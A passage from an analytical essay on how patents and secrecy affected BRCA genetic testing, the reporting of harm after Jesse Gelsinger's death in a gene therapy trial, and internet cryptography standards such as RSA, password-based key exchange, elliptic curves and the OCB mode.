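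In a 2003 survey of laboratory directors by Cho and colleagues, nine laboratories reported that Myriad had enforced its BRCA patents against them. Of the directors surveyed, 53% said they had decided against developing a test because of patents or licenses. The directors named 12 tests that they could no longer perform. Of the 22 patents involved, universities and research institutes held 15, and 13 came from federally funded research. The directors were reporting their own reasons, and they may have dropped some tests partly because few patients wanted them. But many laboratories had been performing each of the 12 tests, so the tests were not obscure.

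Exclusive licensing reduced the number of laboratories offering genetic tests more than the patents themselves did. *Impact of gene patents and licensing practices on access to genetic testing* (Cook-Deegan, DeRienzo and colleagues, 2010) compared BRCA with the genes for inherited colon cancer, which universities and other nonprofits had also patented but licensed nonexclusively. Several laboratories, including Myriad, offered tests for the colon cancer genes.

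The comparison did not show that exclusivity raised the price. Myriad charged $3,120 for the BRCA test, or about $38 for each stretch of DNA it read, compared with about $41 and $49 per stretch for its two colon cancer tests, where it had competitors. But by 2013 the BRCA test cost about $4,100, even though reading DNA had become far cheaper.

Myriad did not sue scientists doing basic research. In 1999 it agreed to give National Cancer Institute researchers cheap tests, with no claim on what they discovered. But it treated some research testing as commercial. It considered a University of Pennsylvania laboratory to be infringing because the laboratory charged other laboratories for tests, even though it tested only patients in the institute's studies. Outside the 1999 agreement, Myriad never gave scientists an assurance they could rely on that it would tolerate their research, and asking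 for permission would have alerted Myriad to work it might object to.

### The mutations the test missed

Myriad's main method was to copy short stretches of the two genes and read their sequence. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so if a large piece was missing from one, the laboratory read that stretch only from the other, and the result looked normal. The method could therefore miss large deletions and other rearrangements even when it read every letter correctly.

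Tom Walsh and colleagues (2006), in *Spectrum of mutations in BRCA1, BRCA2, CHEK2, and TP53*, measured how often a commercial BRCA test missed dangerous mutations in high-risk families. They studied 300 families, each with at least four cases of breast or ovarian cancer, in which the test had found nothing wrong with the BRCA genes. Using several other methods, they tested one person from each family and found dangerous mutations in 52. Of these, 35 people (12% of those tested) had a BRCA rearrangement, and the other 17 had mutations in two genes that the commercial test did not cover. The 12% applies only to women with very strong family histories and negative results, so the share among all women who took the commercial test would have been much lower.

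Wendy Chung, a geneticist, told Congress in 2007 that Myriad had added a test for rearrangements only under pressure from scientists, ten years after it began testing, and that the delay would never have happened in a competitive market. Myriad replied that it had tested for the five most common rearrangements since 2002, which would have caught about a third of the cases that the study counted as missed. It had also started work on a fuller test in 2002, presented results in 2004 and launched the test in 2006. In 2010, a federal advisory committee on genetics accepted that this work was already under way but noted that the study may have sped it up.

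Colon cancer testing partly supports Myriad's defense. Several laboratories competed to offer it in 2008, but many charged extra for rearrangement tests and some did not offer them for every gene, so competition did not guarantee a complete test. Still, a doctor who knew about the gap could send a colon cancer sample to a laboratory that covered it. Doctors had no alternative to Myriad for BRCA testing, and Myriad at first included the fuller test only for higher-risk patients and charged others about $700 for it.

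The patents prevented other clinical laboratories from selling patients a better test based on what Walsh and colleagues found, but did not prevent the discovery itself.

### Second opinions and the federal committee

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society's *Gene Patents and Licensing Practices and Their Impact on Patient Access* (2010) was the federal government's main review of these problems. One of its main concerns was the lack of second opinions. One woman who joined the lawsuit against Myriad had wanted one but had to make major medical decisions on Myriad's result alone. The committee also considered it most reliable to ensure quality by having laboratories test the same samples and compare results, which a sole provider cannot do.

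Beyond Myriad, the committee found that some laboratories that tested many genes at once were not reporting medically significant results for patented genes because they feared a lawsuit. It also described the case of long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can kill. Between 2002 and 2004, two successive exclusive licensees enforced their patents before they had a commercial test of their own. For 18 months, patients could get the test only from research laboratories without the certification required for clinical work. The committee had no record of patients harmed by this, and the case study it relied on described the effect as small but real.

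The committee found no genetic test that had needed exclusive rights to reach patients. More than 50 laboratories offered tests for cystic fibrosis under a nonexclusive license. The committee recommended that Congress exempt patient testing and research from liability for infringing gene patents, while keeping the patents enforceable for treatments. Members approved the recommendations 12 to 1, with one abstention, and three members wrote a dissent. Congress did not adopt the exemption.

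Most of the directors in Cho's survey, however, thought that patents had not affected the quality of testing. Kathleen Liddell and colleagues had argued that consistent standards are easier to keep in one or two laboratories than in many, especially for complex tests. Myriad's test was also accurate for the kinds of mutation it was designed to find, and the company offered relatives free tests to help interpret unclear results. These are good arguments about average quality, but an independent check is still needed. The National Research Council had suggested allowing other laboratories to verify a sole provider's results. The advisory committee doubted that any laboratory would maintain a test just for that purpose, which seems right.

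Patents also limited genetic testing outside the United States, though Myriad never became the sole provider in any other country. Canada's provincial health systems ignored its patents. In Europe, *Continental drift?* reports that the share of clinical laboratories that had refrained from offering a genetic test because of a patent rose from 7% in 2008 to 15% in 2017.

### Myriad's private data

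A BRCA test often finds a variant, or difference in the DNA, whose effect on cancer risk is unknown. Cheon, Mozersky and Cook-Deegan (2014), in *Variants of uncertain significance in BRCA*, note that such results make it harder to advise patients. Laboratories learn a variant's effect by studying many people who have it and checking whether relatives who share it develop cancer. A laboratory with more data can therefore give fewer uncertain answers, and other laboratories need its data to check its conclusions.

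By its own account, Myriad supplied about 18,000 entries, roughly 80% of the total, to the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database. In late 2004 it stopped contributing most of its data. *Our Shared Code*, an article written after the 2013 ruling, reports Myriad's claim that only 3% of its tests gave uncertain results, compared with about 20% at most European laboratories. Myriad was using this difference to market its tests in Europe, but outsiders could not check the claim because the data needed to confirm it was in the company's private database.

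Clinics and patients found a way around this. Myriad sent a report to every patient's doctor, so clinics began removing the names and pooling the reports in ClinVar, a public database that NIH supports. The Forward reported that the pooled reports included hundreds of variants that Myriad itself classified as uncertain. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical society asks DNA testing companies to share findings in public database* reported that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had singled out Myriad and urged it to share. The college was responding to news that Myriad, despite having the largest database, had changed its classification of one BRCA variant from harmful to uncertain.

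Myriad has questioned the quality of the public data, a position summed up by the BioWorld headline *Myriad study shows discrepancies in Clinvar database for hereditary cancer classification*. Laboratories do sometimes classify the same variant differently in ClinVar. But people can see those disagreements only because the laboratories publish their classifications, and Myriad could have helped to resolve them.

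Myriad protected its BRCA variant data as a trade secret, so the patents did not directly cause the secrecy. It shared the data during its first six years of exclusivity and kept them private for about a decade after losing exclusivity. But the patents concentrated the data, because Myriad's laboratory ran nearly every full BRCA test in the United States for 15 years. Without exclusivity, several laboratories would have held parts of the same information, and no single company could have withheld most of it. According to 360Dx's *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023*, the company eventually agreed to contribute to ClinVar. Its original BRCA patents would have expired by about 2016 even if the Supreme Court had upheld them.

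## Financial stakes and the reporting of harm in gene therapy

Doctors who doubted Myriad's test could at least study the patients it had missed. But the researchers running a clinical trial are usually the first to see harm from the treatment, and everyone else depends on their reports. If those researchers own part of a company that hopes to sell the treatment, reporting harm honestly can cost them money. The best-known case is a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), in which 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died on September 17, 1999.

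### The trial at Penn

In gene therapy, doctors put a working gene into a patient's cells, often using a disabled virus to carry it. Gelsinger had too little ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. Without treatment, ammonia builds up and can damage the brain or kill. About half of the babies with the severe form die in their first month. Gelsinger's deficiency was partial, and he managed it with diet and drugs.

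James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, ran the trial with Mark Batshaw and Steven Raper. They put the OTC gene into a weakened adenovirus, a type of virus that causes colds, and infused it into the artery that supplies the liver. The trial's main purpose was to find a safe dose. The researchers treated 18 people in six groups, and the last group's dose was 300 times the first group's.

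The FDA had asked whether the trial should instead treat severely ill babies, who might otherwise die. The researchers chose stable adults because adults could give their own consent, and because it would be hard to tell harm caused by the virus from harm caused by the disease in a dying baby. These reasons are reasonable, but stable adults had less to gain from the treatment than dying babies did, and more to lose.

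Gelsinger was the second person in the highest-dose group. By the second evening after the infusion he was essentially comatose. Several of his organs failed, and he died four days after the infusion. NIH believed his was the first death caused by gene transfer itself.

### Who owned Genovo

Wilson and a colleague, Mariann Grossman, had founded Genovo in 1992, and the company had the right to market his gene transfer discoveries. According to BioWorld's *Biogen Jumps Into Gene Therapy*, Biogen agreed to pay Genovo $35 million over five years for exclusive rights to its products for two genetic diseases and to 20 more gene therapy drugs. By 1999 Genovo was giving Wilson's institute more than $4 million a year, about a fifth of its funding. Wilson and his family owned 30% of the company in nonvoting shares. Penn, which had approved the arrangement, owned a much smaller share.

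In August 2000 Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo in a deal that Seachrist valued at $67 million. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000) put Wilson's share at about $13.5 million in stock and reported that he said he had no role in the decision to merge. He has since said that he made much less than that.

OTC deficiency affects only about one person in 40,000 to 80,000, so a treatment for it would probably not have made much money. A successful trial would have been more valuable as evidence that the virus could safely deliver genes to the liver, which could have helped Genovo sell treatments for other diseases.

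### What the regulators found

The researchers had agreed to stop the trial if two patients had moderate reactions or one had a severe reaction, and to resume only after giving the FDA and Penn's review board an acceptable explanation. In the fourth group, one patient's liver enzymes rose sharply, a sign of liver damage. The researchers got the FDA's permission to treat another patient, who had the same reaction. They then treated a third without calling the agency, and that patient had the reaction too. They sent a written summary about two months later and moved on to a higher dose without discussing it with the FDA. Raper later told the RAC, the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy trials, that the summary had included a request to continue, but that the researchers should have called.

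The FDA also found problems with eligibility. William Raub, a health department official, told a Senate subcommittee that the institute had failed to ensure that only eligible people took part or that Penn's review board received complete and accurate information (Raub 2000, *Statement by William F. Raub*). Gelsinger's ammonia level had met the trial's limit when he enrolled but was higher on the day of the infusion. The researchers had also agreed to treat men only as the third patient in each group. They got permission to change this for the fifth group but did not ask again before treating Gelsinger.

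The Gelsinger family's main complaint was about consent. According to Zimmer's (2013) profile of Wilson, they learned only later that he owned part of Genovo and that some animals had died after infusions. The researchers had thought these deaths irrelevant because the animals received far higher doses. The monkeys that died had received about 17 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight. However, an FDA reviewer told the RAC that the consent form the agency reviewed had mentioned monkey deaths, so someone had previously considered them worth disclosing.

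No one can know whether stopping the trial would have saved Gelsinger. The earlier patients had recovered, and monkeys that later received his dose from the same batch of virus had only minor liver damage. But stopping would have required the researchers to explain the liver reactions before giving anyone ten times as much virus.

In January 2000 the FDA halted the trial and seven other projects at the institute. The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had led to the death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), the FDA accused Wilson of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated" its rules and moved to bar him from testing experimental drugs.

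Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within two months on undisclosed terms. The Justice Department pursued the case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who make false statements to get federal money. It alleged that the reactions should have ended the study and that reports to the FDA, NIH and the review boards had misrepresented them. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) gives the settlement terms. Penn paid $517,496, and Children's National Medical Center, which also took part in the study, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor a clinical trial for five years and agreed to lecture and write an article about the lessons of the case. The institutions and researchers admitted nothing and maintained that their conduct had been lawful. The government's announcement did not mention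 Genovo.

### The reports NIH never received

After Gelsinger died, NIH asked everyone running trials with adenoviruses for their safety data. Researchers reported 691 serious adverse events, meaning deaths, hospital stays and other grave medical problems during a trial, whatever their cause. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*, a digest of newspaper reports, says 652 of these were new to NIH, so researchers had reported only 39, or less than 6%, as the rules required. NIH raised the total to 970 in March 2000, according to California Healthline's *Human Trials*.

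In Patterson (2000), *Statement of Amy Patterson*, the director of the NIH office that oversaw this research told the Senate that most of the events came from the patients' diseases, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the viruses such as fever. The figures therefore do not mean that gene therapy had harmed hundreds of people. According to Raub, the FDA and NIH compared records and found that researchers had reported the events to the FDA on time.

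NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a review by outside advisers, describes how the two agencies' rules differed.

| | FDA | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to report | The trial's sponsor | The lead investigator |
| What they had to report quickly | Serious, unexpected events associated with the treatment | Any serious event |
| Deadline | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Immediately |
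| Could the public see the report? | Usually only if the sponsor agreed | Yes |
| Could the agency stop a trial? | Yes | No, but it could withdraw funding |

Researchers had therefore told the FDA, which kept reports confidential, but neglected to tell NIH, which made them public. A single trial might have fewer than 20 patients, so a dangerous pattern might become visible only when somebody combined the results of several trials. The FDA could warn other sponsors, but patients deciding whether to volunteer and scientists planning new trials relied on what NIH published.

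### What companies wanted kept confidential

Some sponsors did send reports to NIH but marked them confidential. The RAC discussed this problem two weeks before Gelsinger died, at a meeting that Wilson attended. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1999), the drug company Schering had written to NIH in August to complain that the agency was asking for "confidential and proprietary" information about gene therapy trials. Other applicants had marked whole trial plans "Entirely Confidential," which prevented the committee from discussing them in public.

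Claudia Mickelson, the committee's chair, said the committee did not want to force companies to reveal anything they might patent. She thought companies could keep production processes, patentable items and financial information confidential, but not a trial's design, consent forms or rules for choosing patients. Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist on the committee, saw no justification for keeping adverse events secret. A representative of the drug company Rhône-Poulenc replied that some companies regarded the entire gene therapy process as intellectual property, and that bad publicity could hurt products close to approval.

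Patent law explains only part of why the companies wanted these reports kept confidential, because reporting a patient's fever rarely discloses an invention. Their stronger arguments were that the FDA already treated such reports as confidential, and that the public might blame a treatment for deaths the disease had caused. An FDA official at the meeting thought that companies mistrusted the public too much. He and an NIH official described a trial about which a newspaper had heard that gene therapy was killing patients. The investigators presented the case to the RAC in public, which reassured people that the treatment had not directly caused the problems.

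The committee voted 10 to 1 to start drafting a rule. In November 1999 NIH proposed that adverse event reports contain no trade secrets and that NIH treat them as public except in unusual cases. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, objected that the reports would include confidential commercial information and that NIH wanted immediate reports even of events unrelated to the treatment. BIO instead offered voluntary reports of events that were serious, unexpected and related to the treatment.

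The companies got much of what they wanted on what to report and when, but not on secrecy. BioCentury's *RAC retreats a bit on adverse events* (2000) reported that by July 2000 the committee was backing immediate reports only for events related to the treatment. The rule NIH finished in late 2001 required investigators to report, on the FDA's schedule, serious events that were unexpected and associated with the treatment. It barred them from including trade secrets or marking the reports confidential.

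Macklin and two other members of the NIH advisory group had wanted researchers to report every serious event as it happened, whether or not it was related to the therapy. They argued that too much about gene therapy was still unknown. This is a strong argument, because if only related events must be reported, a researcher who wrongly attributes a death to the disease will not report it. Researchers with a financial stake have an extra reason to make that mistake. But the old rule had already required researchers to report every serious event, and few had followed it.

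In 2019, NIH stopped collecting these reports and ended the RAC's reviews of gene therapy trials, leaving the work to the FDA. A 2007 law requires sponsors of many later-stage trials to post adverse events online, but it exempts phase 1 safety trials like the one at Penn.

### Ownership and other causes

Some researchers said they had not reported to NIH because they thought the duty ended when the RAC lost its power to approve trials, a change NIH completed in 1997. Patterson answered that the duty had never changed and that NIH reminded every investigator of it by letter. Other researchers admitted that public reports of deaths and illnesses could "shake investor confidence" in a company, even when the new genes had not caused the harm. LeRoy Walters, the former RAC member, told the Senate that researchers did not take NIH's role seriously, according to California Healthline.

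Walters's explanation fits the evidence best. The FDA could stop a trial, and researchers generally reported to it. NIH could only withdraw funding, and it had just reduced its committee, the RAC, to an advisory role. The company Chiron treated three hemophilia patients before the RAC discussed its trial, although the FDA had asked it to wait. But concern about investors is also consistent with the evidence, since only the reports to NIH were public. The totals do not separate researchers who owned shares from those who did not, so it is unclear from them how much ownership mattered.

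Carelessness in other gene therapy trials did not require a financial stake. The FDA accused Jeffrey Isner, a heart specialist at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston, of enrolling ineligible patients. One had a lung mass that doubled in size after treatment, and Isner's team allegedly did not report it. Isner had helped to found a company to develop the treatment, but the FDA attributed the violations to "a serious lack of knowledge" of his responsibilities. At St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, researchers had not properly tested a stock of virus for HIV and hepatitis C before using it to treat children with cancer. The FDA's tests found no contamination, and Raub mentions no company in describing the case.

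Raub told the Senate that laws passed in the early 1980s to promote technology transfer had drawn academic researchers, and even universities, into commercial ventures. The main one, the Bayh-Dole Act, made stakes like Wilson's more common, though Herbert Boyer had one in Genentech before it passed. The *Chakrabarty* ruling probably mattered less than the Act.

At Penn, the money could have affected what the researchers told volunteers. Genovo was paying for much of the institute's work, which gave the university a reason not to look too closely. The money is a weaker explanation for the researchers' failure to call the FDA about the liver reactions. Wilson also wanted to be the scientist who made gene therapy work, and families with dying children were urging the researchers on. Martin Cline had hidden his experiment from reviewers in 1980 mainly to get ahead of other scientists. The Penn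 researchers also reported Gelsinger's death to NIH immediately, as the rules required, although the death was far more damaging to Genovo than the liver reactions.

### Wilson's later account

In December 1999 the researchers presented the case to the RAC. Batshaw apologized for not telling the committee that the team had changed how it gave the virus. Wilson said that no animal study had shown the lung damage that Gelsinger suffered. He suggested that future trials raise doses in smaller steps, because the virus seemed to do little harm up to a certain dose and much more above it. Wilson has denied that money influenced him.

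For years afterward Wilson avoided the press. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *An Interview with James M. Wilson* (2001), he would not discuss the FDA's investigation. In 2009 he published the article that the settlement required, concluding that researchers cannot manage the appearance of a conflict of interest in a closely watched trial. In a separate article that year, he warned stem cell scientists about what had gone wrong in gene therapy, including a theory that seemed bound to work, desperate patients, overenthusiastic scientists, and investors who rewarded promises without results. Because the settlement required the first article, it may not fully explain his motives, but the second convincingly describes the pressures on the field.

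His conduct in 2018 may be better evidence of what he learned. That January he left the scientific advisory board of Solid Biosciences, a gene therapy company, because he was concerned about high doses of a different virus. He and his colleagues then published a paper showing that such doses had severely harmed monkeys and piglets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that a start-up he had co-founded had raised $65 million to test a new treatment for OTC deficiency, this time in babies.

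### Conflict-of-interest rules

Since 1995, federal rules had required universities with NIH grants to identify and manage their researchers' financial conflicts. Universities had to tell NIH that a conflict existed and that they had dealt with it, but had to describe the conflict only if NIH asked. After Gelsinger's death, the health department promised clearer guidance and asked Congress to let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations.

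The rules changed little for a decade. In 2009 the department's inspector general reported that 90% of the universities it reviewed let researchers decide for themselves which of their financial interests were related to their research. A 2011 regulation gave that decision to the universities. It also lowered the disclosure threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 and required universities to report details of each conflict to NIH and make them available to the public.

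These changes would have made Wilson's shares easier for the public to discover, but the old rules already required him to disclose a 30% stake to Penn, and Penn had approved it. The 2011 regulation does not cover a university's own investments, such as Penn's stake in Genovo.

Studies of the 2011 rule have mostly measured disclosures and costs. In a survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges, 71 institutions reported spending more than $22 million to implement it. The spending figure does not show whether researchers now report harm more promptly. Rosa Ahn and colleagues studied 195 drug trials published in 2013 and found that lead investigators had financial ties to the drug's maker in 76% of the trials with favorable results and 49% of the others. Companies may seek out investigators who work on promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to doubt that disclosure alone solves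 the problem.

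## Patents on computer security methods

Gene therapy patents covered treatments that might harm people, but some patents cover precautions, so anyone who wants to take the precaution needs the owner's permission. Encryption provides good evidence about such patents because engineers discussed them on public mailing lists while deciding which methods every product should support. The engineers often chose a slower or less proven method to avoid a patent, or waited for the patent to expire. American export controls also held encryption back in the 1990s, and the government relaxed them in the same year the most important patent expired.

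### RSA and the first internet standards

In older forms of encryption, the sender and recipient share a secret key, which they have to exchange safely beforehand. In public-key encryption, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented at MIT in 1977, was the first practical public-key method. The user picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product, n, along with another number, e. A sender turns a message m into c, the remainder after dividing m<sup>e</sup> by n. Recovering m is easy for anyone who knows the primes, and nobody has found a practical way to do it without them when they are large enough. The same keys can also produce digital signatures.

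The Patent Office granted MIT's RSA patent in September 1983, two years after *Diehr* made patents on computerized methods easier to get. The inventors had described RSA in public before they applied, so the patent, like Stanford's on gene splicing, covered only the United States. MIT licensed it exclusively to the company the inventors had founded, later called RSA Security. The company charged up to $20,000 for its programming tools, according to IT World Canada's *RSA encryption patent released*. *Cyber ciphers unchained* (Lillington, 2000) reports that the Irish company Baltimore Technologies complained RSA Security also took a royalty on each product sold and barred foreign companies from selling RSA products in the United States.

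The main alternative was Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Stanford held a patent on it until 1997. In the early 1990s one partnership controlled the licensing of both patents, so an American developer who wanted public-key encryption had to deal with that partnership.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, usually requires every product to include at least one common method so that any two products can communicate. Many of its engineers did not want to require a method that people had to pay for. By September 1997 the Diffie-Hellman patent had expired, and the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) was free to use. A message from that month, *Re: IETF S/MIME* (1997), described a trend in the working groups toward requiring these two methods and making RSA optional. In *Re: patent freedom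 & compatibility* (1997), another participant wrote that the group working on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, "was ordered" to do so.

| Standard | Required before the RSA patent expired | Required afterward |
|---|---|---|
| S/MIME, for secure email | Diffie-Hellman and DSA (1999) | RSA for encrypting keys (2004) |
| TLS, for web connections | Diffie-Hellman and DSA (1999) | RSA (2006) |
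| DNSSEC, for signing internet address records | DSA (1999) | RSA (2001) |

The return to RSA is good evidence that the patent had caused the earlier choices. For email, the link is explicit. In *S/MIME Version 3 Message Specification*, Ramsdell (1999) recommended RSA but did not require it. A year later, in *S/MIME Version 3.1 Message Specification Addendum*, Ramsdell (2000) proposed requiring it "in light of the expiration" of the patent. The link is less clear for the address records. In *RSA/SHA-1 SIGs and RSA KEYs in the Domain Name System (DNS)*, Eastlake (2001) did not mention the patent and noted that checking a DSA signature took about ten times as long as checking an RSA one. RSA's owner had also already agreed to free use of the method for these records.

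Standards that avoided the RSA patent by requiring Diffie-Hellman and DSA probably did little harm to web users' security. Both methods were sound, and the big browser companies had paid to use RSA and kept using it. Pinsent Masons' *encryption patent is released two weeks early* estimated that about 90% of products sold with encryption used RSA, so most people were not using the method the standards required. Years later, some company directory software had only recently added that method, according to the message *authmeth TLS ciphersuites*.

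The RSA patent was a bigger problem for free software, which has no sales revenue to pay royalties. SSH, which lets administrators log in to distant computers without exposing their passwords, relied on RSA. Fumerola (2000), a developer of the free operating system FreeBSD, wrote that October that systems could now come with SSH switched on by default without patent worries, as FreeBSD's latest version did. This is the most direct evidence that the patent had denied users a protection they would otherwise have had.

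### Export controls and other delays

Phil Zimmermann wrote the email encryption program PGP. According to Lillington, he said after the patent ended that it and similar patents had held back public-key encryption more than the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, had. He was not neutral, since he had fought with RSA's owners over PGP. But he also had reason to blame the government, which had investigated him for three years over the program's spread abroad.

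Export controls play a larger part in the standards groups' records than in Zimmermann's account. Until January 2000, American companies could not freely export strong encryption, so they sold foreign customers versions with keys short enough to guess. According to Christopher Allen's minutes (1997) of a TLS meeting that April, the difficulty in choosing a required method was that a strong one would make compliant products impossible to export, while a weak one would defeat the purpose. The minutes do not mention patents as the difficulty. The group decided not to require any method, and the order to use unpatented methods came later. Tim Dierks, an editor of the TLS standard, had looked for a method that was publicly described, exportable and already in use by Netscape or Microsoft, and believed there was none.

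Schiller (1999), who helped direct the IETF's security work, wrote that the IETF normally refused to standardize weak encryption for export but made an exception for TLS because the weak versions were already in wide use. Some servers still accepted these weak versions in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use them. The RSA patent did not leave behind a vulnerability of this kind.

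Secure email helps test both explanations. RSA was always free to use outside the United States and has been free everywhere since 2000, yet few people anywhere encrypt their email. Speakers at the conference Lillington attended blamed this on programs that were hard to use, products that did not work together and companies that fought over standards. Rivest had predicted in Computerworld's *Clock Ticking on Key Encryption Patent* that the patent's expiration would "not have much effect," and for large companies he was mostly right.

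### Logging in with a password

Most people choose passwords that a computer can guess. If an attacker records a login protected only by such a password, the recording may be enough to test billions of guesses without contacting the server. Password-based key exchange prevents this. Both sides use the password to agree on a strong key, and an eavesdropper can't use their messages to check guesses. An attacker has to try each guess on the server, which can block them after a few failures.

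Steven Bellovin and Michael Merritt of AT&T Bell Labs published the first method, Encrypted Key Exchange, in 1992. AT&T patented it, and the patent later passed to Lucent. David Jablon patented another method, SPEKE, which Phoenix Technologies licensed commercially. Thomas Wu at Stanford designed a third, the Secure Remote Password protocol (SRP), to get around the existing patents. Stanford patented SRP as well but let anyone use it for free.

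Stanford licensed its SRP patent for free, but Lucent's and Phoenix's patents might also have covered SRP. An IETF group working on iSCSI, a way of connecting computers to storage over a network, had planned to require SRP. In 2002, after questions arose about the patents, it switched to an older method, CHAP. CHAP lets an eavesdropper test password guesses, so the patents led the group to choose weaker protection.

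Designing around patents also led to security weaknesses. An early version of SRP let someone impersonating the server test two password guesses in each attempt, and Wu had to revise it. Dan Harkins later proposed Dragonfly, another method that developers could use without a license. The Wi-Fi industry adopted it for WPA3, its 2018 security standard. Within about a year, researchers showed that some devices' response times leaked information about the password.

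Before WPA3, anyone near a home network could record a device connecting and then guess the password offline. Patents seem to be part of the reason this weakness lasted from 2004 to 2018, since the SPEKE patent expired in 2017. They were not the whole reason, because a separate standard for linking Wi-Fi devices directly to one another had included Dragonfly since 2011. Manufacturers also had to keep new routers working with a huge number of old devices.

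Use of password-authenticated key exchange grew after the patents expired, though mostly inside single companies' products. Apple uses SRP to protect stored passwords, and WhatsApp uses a newer method, OPAQUE, for encrypted backups. Websites rarely use these methods because sending the password over an encrypted connection is good enough for most of them, and browsers have no built-in support for anything better. Free licenses in the 1990s therefore probably would not have changed much on the web.

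### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA and Diffie-Hellman with much smaller keys, by doing arithmetic on the points of a curve. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed the method independently in 1985, and neither patented the basic idea. Certicom, a Canadian company, later acquired many patents on efficient ways to implement it. In 2003 the NSA paid Certicom $25 million for rights to 26 patents, for use in products that protect national security information.

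Developers outside that program could not easily tell which techniques were safe to use. EIP's *The contentious role of intellectual property in cryptographic standardisation* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, who described a "popular rumour" that the field was "a patent minefield" and argued that many of the patents were irrelevant. But a lawsuit costs a developer money even if the developer wins, and Certicom sued Sony in 2007. Fedora, a free operating system sponsored by the software company Red Hat, left elliptic curves out of its main encryption library until 2013. In 2011 three engineers published a description of elliptic curve cryptography for the IETF that used only techniques published by 1994, so that people could follow it without worrying about later patents.

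EIP, a patent law firm, reasonably attributes the slow start to the rumor, the patents and competition from RSA. It also says, wrongly, that elliptic curves were never widely adopted. Google turned on elliptic-curve key exchange for its websites in 2011. Many others followed after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the NSA's surveillance in 2013, because the method can generate a fresh key for each connection with little computation. The 2018 version of TLS requires products to support an elliptic curve. Old devices that could not handle the method also delayed adoption, and they disappeared gradually while the patents were expiring.

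Lawsuits continue over patents from this period. According to Unified Patents' *Malikie cryptography patent challenged* (2026), Malikie Innovations has sued three Bitcoin mining companies over a patent on the kind of arithmetic used in elliptic curve cryptography. Malikie bought much of its portfolio from BlackBerry, which had acquired Certicom in 2009. In July, Unified Patents, which challenges patents on behalf of companies, asked the Patent Office to re-examine the patent in these suits.

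### The OCB mode

Ciphers such as AES scramble data in blocks of 128 bits. A "mode" is a procedure for applying the cipher to a whole message. Older modes kept a message secret but did not detect tampering, so engineers added a separate check that roughly doubled the work. OCB, a mode that Phillip Rogaway of the University of California, Davis, published with colleagues in 2001, encrypts a message and detects tampering in a single pass. It built on work by Charanjit Jutla of IBM. Rogaway, IBM and a third group all applied for patents.

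Wi-Fi urgently needed such a mode because researchers had just broken its original encryption. The group writing the new standard put OCB in its draft. Members then objected that the draft called its cipher free of patent claims but told manufacturers to get a license for the mode, according to IEEE's *motions to resolve comments on aes algorithms*. In November 2001, *AES Mode Choices* (Ferguson, Housley and Whiting, 2001) urged the group to combine two older, unpatented techniques instead. *AES modes* (Rogaway, 2001) conceded that much of their criticism was valid.

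The following June, Rogaway (2002) offered manufacturers a license for a single payment of $100,000 for Wi-Fi products, or $200,000 for almost any product, with no royalties. Noncommercial use was free. These terms were simple, public and cheap for a large manufacturer, but the group still chose the unpatented combination, called CCM. Rogaway attributes the choice to "politics and patent-avoidance" in his slides, *The Evolution of Authenticated Encryption*. A manufacturer that paid him might also have had to pay IBM or the third group, and he could not promise that it wouldn't.

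The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted CCM and later a faster unpatented mode, GCM. In *OCB*, a guide to the mode, Rogaway reports hearing from NIST staff that the agency was reluctant to standardize a patented mode. He estimates that OCB is usually two to six times as fast as its rivals, but processor makers have since added instructions that speed up GCM. Users lost speed but not security, because CCM and GCM also protect messages well when used correctly.

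In 2013 Rogaway began to offer free licenses for open-source software and for other software with no military use. As Leichter (2014) noted, none of the exceptions covered everyone who followed the published OCB standard. In *Proposal to include AEAD OCB mode* (2017), a participant in the OpenPGP group, which maintains the standard that grew out of PGP, reported that the group disliked OCB because of the patents. The proposal was to require EAX, a slower mode, and make OCB optional. In *ISE seeks help with some crypto drafts* (2019), the engineer Paul Wouters expressed "strong reservations" about another OCB proposal because of the patents and Rogaway's constraints on use. The Broad Institute's limits on gene editing did not deter Monsanto, but a standard has to suit users whose plans are unknown.

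Rogaway stopped paying the fees that kept his OCB patents in force and confirmed in *OCB patents are abandoned* (Rogaway 2021) that anyone could use OCB. The 2024 OpenPGP standard requires it. In late 2025 Werner Koch, who maintains the encryption program GnuPG, wrote that OCB "is meanwhile widely used" (Koch 2025, *Question/Bug?*). OpenPGP's rapid adoption of OCB after Rogaway gave up the patents suggests that they had been the main obstacle there. GnuPG and others then split over the standard, which created a new obstacle. In Mozilla's *Disable support for LibrePGP v5 AEAD/OCB decryption*, a developer of the Thunderbird email program proposed turning off OCB until the split was resolved.

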